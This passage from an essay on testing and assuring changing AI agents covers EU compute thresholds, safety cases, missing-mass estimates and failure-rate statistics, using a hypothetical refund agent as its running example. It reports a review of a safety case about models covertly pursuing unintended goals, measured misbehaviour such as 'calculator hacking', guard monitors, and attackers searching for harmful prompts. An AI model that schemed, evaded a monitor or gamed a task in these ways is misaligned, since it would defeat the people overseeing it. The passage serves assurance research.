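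If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed value. The threshold is then a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk, a legal category for the most capable models, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification and the data used for it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the guidelines are not legally binding and that each case needs its own assessment, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reports that the rules for these models became enforceable on 2 August 2026.

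The Commission uses a relative threshold because a fixed one would treat modifiers of large and small models differently. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training data, so the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. The Commission also expects a modification above the threshold to change the model significantly, in ways the original provider couldn't reasonably have foreseen.

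But modifications far below the threshold can also change behavior. If a model was originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, retraining all its weights would reach the threshold at about 5 trillion tokens. A shop that fine-tuned the model on 10,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each would use 10 million tokens, one 500,000th of the threshold amount, and could teach the model to approve nearly every refund.

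Memory and skills can change a system's behavior without any training compute. Zhao and colleagues' agents became less safe even though their weights stayed the same. In one of Lin and colleagues' comparisons, a learned skill document raised a 27-billion-parameter model's trading score by 1.96 points, nearly as much as the 2.19 points from fine-tuning. Conversely, a company could use a third of the original compute to train a model on more data of the same kind and change its behavior very little.

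The criterion also doesn't apply to changes by the original provider. The European Commission treats any later training by that provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much compute the training uses. Providers of models with systemic risk must still assess those risks throughout that lifecycle.

In the Commission's defense, the threshold decides who has a provider's duties, not how much testing a modified model needs. A company that builds a modified model into a product may also have separate duties under the Act's rules for AI systems. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the threshold now, and says it may change its approach as the technology develops. Compute is also easier to measure than behavior, but the threshold gives an engineer almost no help in judging whether last month's tests still apply.

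### When a safety case stops applying

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a system that changes, the argument should include the versions it covers, its period of validity and the conditions that would invalidate it.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes what can happen when these limits are missing. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The argument relied on tests of the model's stealth and its awareness of its own situation. The six reviewers couldn't tell whether "the model" included its scaffold, long-term memory and tools. They also found no explanation of what observed behavior would invalidate the safety case.

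The reviewers considered this a fundamental problem because some of the abilities that would undermine the safety case also make a product more useful. The developer was therefore working to increase them while relying on the claim that the model lacked them. The reviewers recommend that developers justify in a safety case how long it remains valid and explain which observations would invalidate it.

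*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through a safety case for a fictional robotics company that uses an AI agent to write code. The challenges it considers include growth in the agent's capabilities while the claim is still in force, the delay between detecting a problem and responding to it, and code in products already shipped, which would remain in customers' robots even if the company withdrew the agent.

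For version C, a shop's safety case could list its assumptions and the event that ends each one:

| The case assumes | Event that requires reassessment | What the engineer has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| The guard is the only route to the bank | Someone adds a payment tool or changes the guard | The proof of the 100-dollar limit |
| The model has the weights that the engineer tested | The developer releases new weights | The tests of policy answers and refund judgment |
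| The system prompt is the one tested | The shop edits it | The tests of anything the edit could affect |
| Memory holds only the permitted kinds of note | An update creates another kind | The tests that use realistic memories |
| Fewer than 1 percent of sampled answers misstate the policy | A weekly sample gives strong evidence of a higher rate | The investigation of the cause, then the policy tests |

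The first four events are changes that software can detect. The last is a change in behavior, which matters because an agent can drift without any one update looking important. An expiry date also protects against changes that neither the software nor the samples detect. For a fast-learning agent, the shop could set the limit in updates instead of days.

The shop could also separate learning from use. Version C would run with a frozen memory while a copy accumulated new notes, and the copy would replace it only after passing the tests. Learning would then take effect in batches, so the shop would have to test perhaps 12 successors a year instead of 365, but a customer's correction might not take effect for a month.

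If a test fails, deleting the faulty note may not be enough because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a stored item can influence later memories, skills and workflows, and those effects may remain. They found little research on repairing the affected items or on testing agents after learning resumes. If the agent has already turned the note about the lamp into a workflow, it is safer to restore the last complete version that passed.

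## Estimating how much of real use remains untested

Each time version C changes, the shop has to decide how many tests the new version must pass. Customers could write an enormous number of different messages, but they write some kinds far more often than others. A set of tests can therefore cover most real use even if it covers almost none of the possible messages, and for many claims the share of real use covered matters more.

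### The chance that the next case is new

The missing mass is the probability that the next case is of a kind nobody has seen yet. The number of kinds seen only once is a good guide to how many are still to come. I. J. Good published an estimate based on this idea in 1953. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts that the estimate came out of codebreaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park.

To see why it works, imagine that the shop sorts 1,001 refund requests into kinds, shuffles them and sets the last one aside. That request is of a new kind if it matches none of the other 1,000, which happens only if its kind appears once in the whole pile. Every request is equally likely to come last, so the chance is the number of kinds that appear once, divided by 1,001. One request more or less hardly matters, so for n cases

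missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If 1,000 requests include 50 such kinds, the chance that the next request is of a new kind is about 50/1,000, or 5 percent.

*Forking* (2026) states that the expected missing mass after n cases exactly equals the expected number of kinds seen once in n + 1 cases, divided by n + 1. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) notes that the estimate's error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n for any distribution. The formula doesn't include the total number of kinds, so a system that accepts millions of kinds of request can still have a small missing mass.

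Ecologists use the estimate to judge how many species a survey has missed, and Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought it into software testing. He ran a fuzzer, a program that generates test inputs automatically, on six security-critical programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved with more inputs, even though the fuzzer chose new inputs partly based on earlier results. But they describe the fuzzer's inputs, which may be very different from real use.

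### Stopping when the estimate looks low

A developer who recomputes the missing mass after every test and stops once it looks low enough will sometimes stop because of a lucky run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it. The paper applies the bound to kinds of failure instead of kinds of request, because a developer can fix or plan for a known failure.

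The method uses an imaginary bet. To test whether the chance of a new kind of failure is below 10 percent, the software starts with a balance of one dollar. It might multiply the balance by 1.05 after each session without a new kind of failure and by 0.55 after each session with one. If the chance is 10 percent or more, the bet makes no profit on average, and the balance has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. If the balance reaches 20 dollars, the developer can stop testing with 95 percent confidence that the chance is below 10 percent. This takes 62 sessions if none of them produces a new kind of failure. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting points.

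Li and colleagues tried this on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model had identified 538 kinds of failure. The missing mass started at about 15 percent, and certifying even that it was below 10 percent took 3,045 sessions on average. The missing mass fell slowly because new kinds of failure kept appearing.

To reduce checking by hand, they also had a language model label most of the sessions. This cut the number of trusted labels from 3,045 to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

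An agent like version C probably has many rare ways to fail, while version A has very few. This is one way openness could slow testing, but the missing mass depends on how often the failures occur, not on the number of open choices.

### Conditions with too few samples

One example of a kind may not be enough to show that a system handles it. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, count the probability of all conditions with fewer than τ samples:

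B(τ) = sum of P(x) over every condition x with N(x) < τ

Here P(x) is the probability of condition x in use and N(x) is the number of samples of it. B(1) is the missing mass.

They used two sets of motion-sensor recordings of people doing activities such as walking and climbing stairs, with 1,674 and 1,533 short segments, and the diagnosis codes from 275 hospital admissions. In the second set, they first treated each of 14 activities as a condition, then divided the activities by sensor tilt and movement intensity, which gave 44 and then 78 conditions. The blind-spot mass rose with each division, although the recordings stayed the same. B(5) was 0.949 both for a still finer division of the first set and for the hospital admissions.

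Pal and colleagues take this match as evidence that poor coverage is a general property of machine-learning systems, but the evidence is weak. A figure of 0.949 means that only 14 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis code that appeared at least five times, which is unsurprising in so small a sample. For the recordings, the figure depends partly on how finely the researchers chose to divide the conditions.

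The calculation is also flawed because Pal and colleagues estimated P(x) by the condition's share of the sample. That share is zero for any condition that never appeared, so B(1) is always zero, however much remains unseen. A simple correction, based on the shuffling argument, is to count the samples whose condition appears τ times or fewer, instead of fewer than τ times. For the 1,000 refund requests, this gives 5 percent for B(1), as before.

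Blind-spot mass shows how much of a system's use depends on generalizing from tested cases to untested ones. A high value doesn't mean the system fails. Version C may correctly handle a request to refund a harmonica after tests with guitars and violins.

### How many tests a failure rate takes

To support a claim about the overall failure rate, the engineer doesn't have to sort cases into kinds at all. If the system fails in a share p of real cases, n independent cases drawn from real use all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or more with 95 percent confidence, this probability has to be 5 percent or less, so n has to be at least log(0.05) / log(1 − p), or about 3/p. For one failure in 10,000, that is 29,956 tests. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give these rounded figures:

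| Failure rate to rule out | Tests without failure, 95% confidence | Tests without failure, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |

As with GenCtrl's sampling bound, the number of configurations or possible inputs makes no difference.

This direct method can give a much tighter bound on the chance of failure than the missing mass does. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that if no test has failed, the Good-Turing estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next test will fail, because a failure would be a new kind of case. For the shop's 1,000 requests, that bound is 5 percent. The direct calculation gives 0.3 percent, because version C probably handles most new kinds of request correctly.

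Ladkin and Littlewood stress that the engineer must detect every failure. If the grader that checks version C's answers about the returns policy misses half the mistakes, the engineer needs about 60,000 tests instead of 30,000. If a test fails, fixing the fault changes the program, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

### Failure rates too low to test

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a required failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than the requirement in the aircraft example. At that rate, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to occur.

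They also examined models that predict reliability from the times between failures as developers remove bugs. They extended the trends from six experimental programs to the required failure rate and estimated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would alone have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. They cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

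Butler and Finelli allow one exception, a system that seldom receives an input and is quick to test. If it receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 16 days. Version C is somewhat like this, since the shop can simulate conversations much faster than customers start them. The shop could plausibly run 3 million simulated conversations, enough to support a claim of one failure in a million.

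But the simulation then becomes the main source of doubt. The retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) observes that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, so confidence now depends more on whether the test environment and the checks on its results are trustworthy. It also rejects the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000, that others had attributed to Littlewood and Strigini. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget.

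OpenAI's results show how large a simulation's error can be. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and used the results to predict how often the model would misbehave after release. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for a behavior called "calculator hacking". The predicted rate was 1.7 cases in 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, a factor of 21 higher, mainly because the simulation differed from the real product. If version C's simulation were wrong by a factor of five, 30,000 passing tests would support only a claim of one failure in 2,000.

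### Adding other evidence

Engineers can also reduce the number of tests with prior evidence that a system has no faults, as in the aircraft example. Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, gives the probability of n uses without failure as

q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ

where q is the probability that the system has no faults and p is its chance of failing on each use if it does have faults. However large n becomes, the result never falls below q. If an engineer who has read version A's rule is 99 percent sure that it is correct, the chance that it never breaks the 100-dollar limit is at least 99 percent, even over a billion refunds.

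Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if engineers want a system that will probably run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only 1,000, almost all of their confidence has to come from before the test. That confidence needs a sound basis, which for version A is a short rule that anyone can check. Rushby argues that machine learning lacks this kind of evidence, because it has training data in place of explicit requirements and a visible design.

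He therefore recommends a separate monitor simple enough to check. With colleagues, he developed a theory for combining evidence about a system with the probability that its monitor has no faults. In the shop's case, if version C attempts no forbidden payment in 2,995 test conversations, the engineer can put the rate of attempts below one in 1,000. A forbidden payment also has to get past the guard. If the engineer is 99 percent sure that the guard has no faults, the probability of a forbidden payment is below about 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. Showing this by testing alone would take about 300,000 conversations.

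However, this figure is partly a degree of belief. If the guard does have a fault, forbidden payments could be as common as one in 1,000.

### When evidence from one shop doesn't apply to another

The 30,000 tests support a claim about the mix of cases the engineer drew them from. If a vendor supplies version C to 20 equally busy shops and samples from all of them, the claim is about the average shop. One shop's system prompt could cause one failure per 1,000 conversations while the other 19 shops have none. The average rate would then be one in 20,000, and the 30,000 tests would have about a 22 percent chance of finding no failures.

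The vendor needs about 600,000 tests to make the same claim about each shop separately, without using evidence from the others. Here, the number of open choices does predict how many tests are needed. Version B's 20 configurations would also need 600,000 tests, and another yes/no option that was free to vary would double that to 1.2 million.

Whether the vendor can pool the results depends on what the engineer knows. In version B, someone who has read the code knows that skipping the inspection doesn't affect the amount paid, so tests with that option on are also evidence about the limit when it is off. Two system prompts are much harder to compare. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody could predict a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another, or measure how similar two programs were. A pilot study of the variance between prompts can help estimate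 averages, but it provides little evidence about rare failures.

The developer of version C's underlying model has a harder problem. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out that nobody knows in advance where people will deploy a general-purpose model. The developer therefore can't draw tests from each product's real use before those products exist.

### When use changes

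Ladkin and Littlewood insist that future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as the tested ones. They describe software whose critical function stops working in maintenance mode. The supplier's records of normal operation don't include the combination of inputs that turns this mode on. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination, the software will fail, even though the new use differs from the recorded use in only that respect.

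Version C's customers will also change what they write, even if its memory and weights stay the same. If gift cards come up in 1 percent of the test conversations but 5 percent of December's, the tests contain too few conversations about them. Li and colleagues correct for such differences by weighting each test result, which in this example gives a gift-card conversation a weight of 5. The correction works only if the engineer knows the size of the shift and the tests include every kind of conversation that will occur.

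The engineer can also allow for the worst case. If no kind of conversation becomes more than five times as common, the failure rate can't rise more than fivefold. Showing that it will stay below one in 10,000 then takes about 150,000 tests instead of 30,000. This may often be too cautious. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues estimate that changes in users' conversations alone would not have made any prediction wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5.

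People can change how they use a system in more ways if it accepts free text. Version A's customers can change only what they return and when, but version C's customers might start pasting in legal threats written by another chatbot.

### When the kinds are arbitrary

The shop's figure of 5 percent depends on how it sorted the requests. If it treats every differently worded message as its own kind, nearly every one of the 1,000 requests is the only one of its kind, and the missing mass is close to 100 percent. If it sorts them only into "damaged", "late" and "changed my mind", the missing mass is probably zero. Open choices make the sorting harder to settle, because each one is another way to divide the cases, and a finer division usually takes more tests to cover.

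A useful division reflects differences that affect the property. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many useful prompt fragments its searches have missed, counting a fragment only if it repeatedly changes the model's measured behavior. But it matches fragments by shared words, so two fragments that mean the same thing in different words may still count as two. Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if the developer's existing fixes wouldn't prevent it. For version C, two 60-dollar refunds on a lamp and two on a vase would then be the same kind of failure, since one rule about the total paid on each item would stop both.

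### When someone tries to cause a failure

The searches for effective prompts showed that random sampling reveals little about what an attacker can find. If ordinary customers write a harmful phrase once in a billion conversations, 30,000 tests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who discovers it can use it in every conversation. Ladkin and Littlewood mention a similar danger with the maintenance mode, which a malicious insider could turn on repeatedly.

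The size of the input space matters here because a larger space gives an attacker more to search. Version A accepts little more than a price and two dates, but version C accepts anything a customer can type. The shop can pay people to attack version C, or use another model to search for harmful messages. But it can't use 30,000 failed attacks to calculate a limit on what the next attacker will achieve, because that person may search differently.

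Even without an attacker, a very low failure rate doesn't limit the harm. Li and colleagues acknowledge that sampling can't bound the expected cost of unseen failures if a single failure could do unlimited damage. The guard caps refunds at 2,000 dollars a day, but the shop has no such cap on the cost of a false promise that version C makes to a customer.
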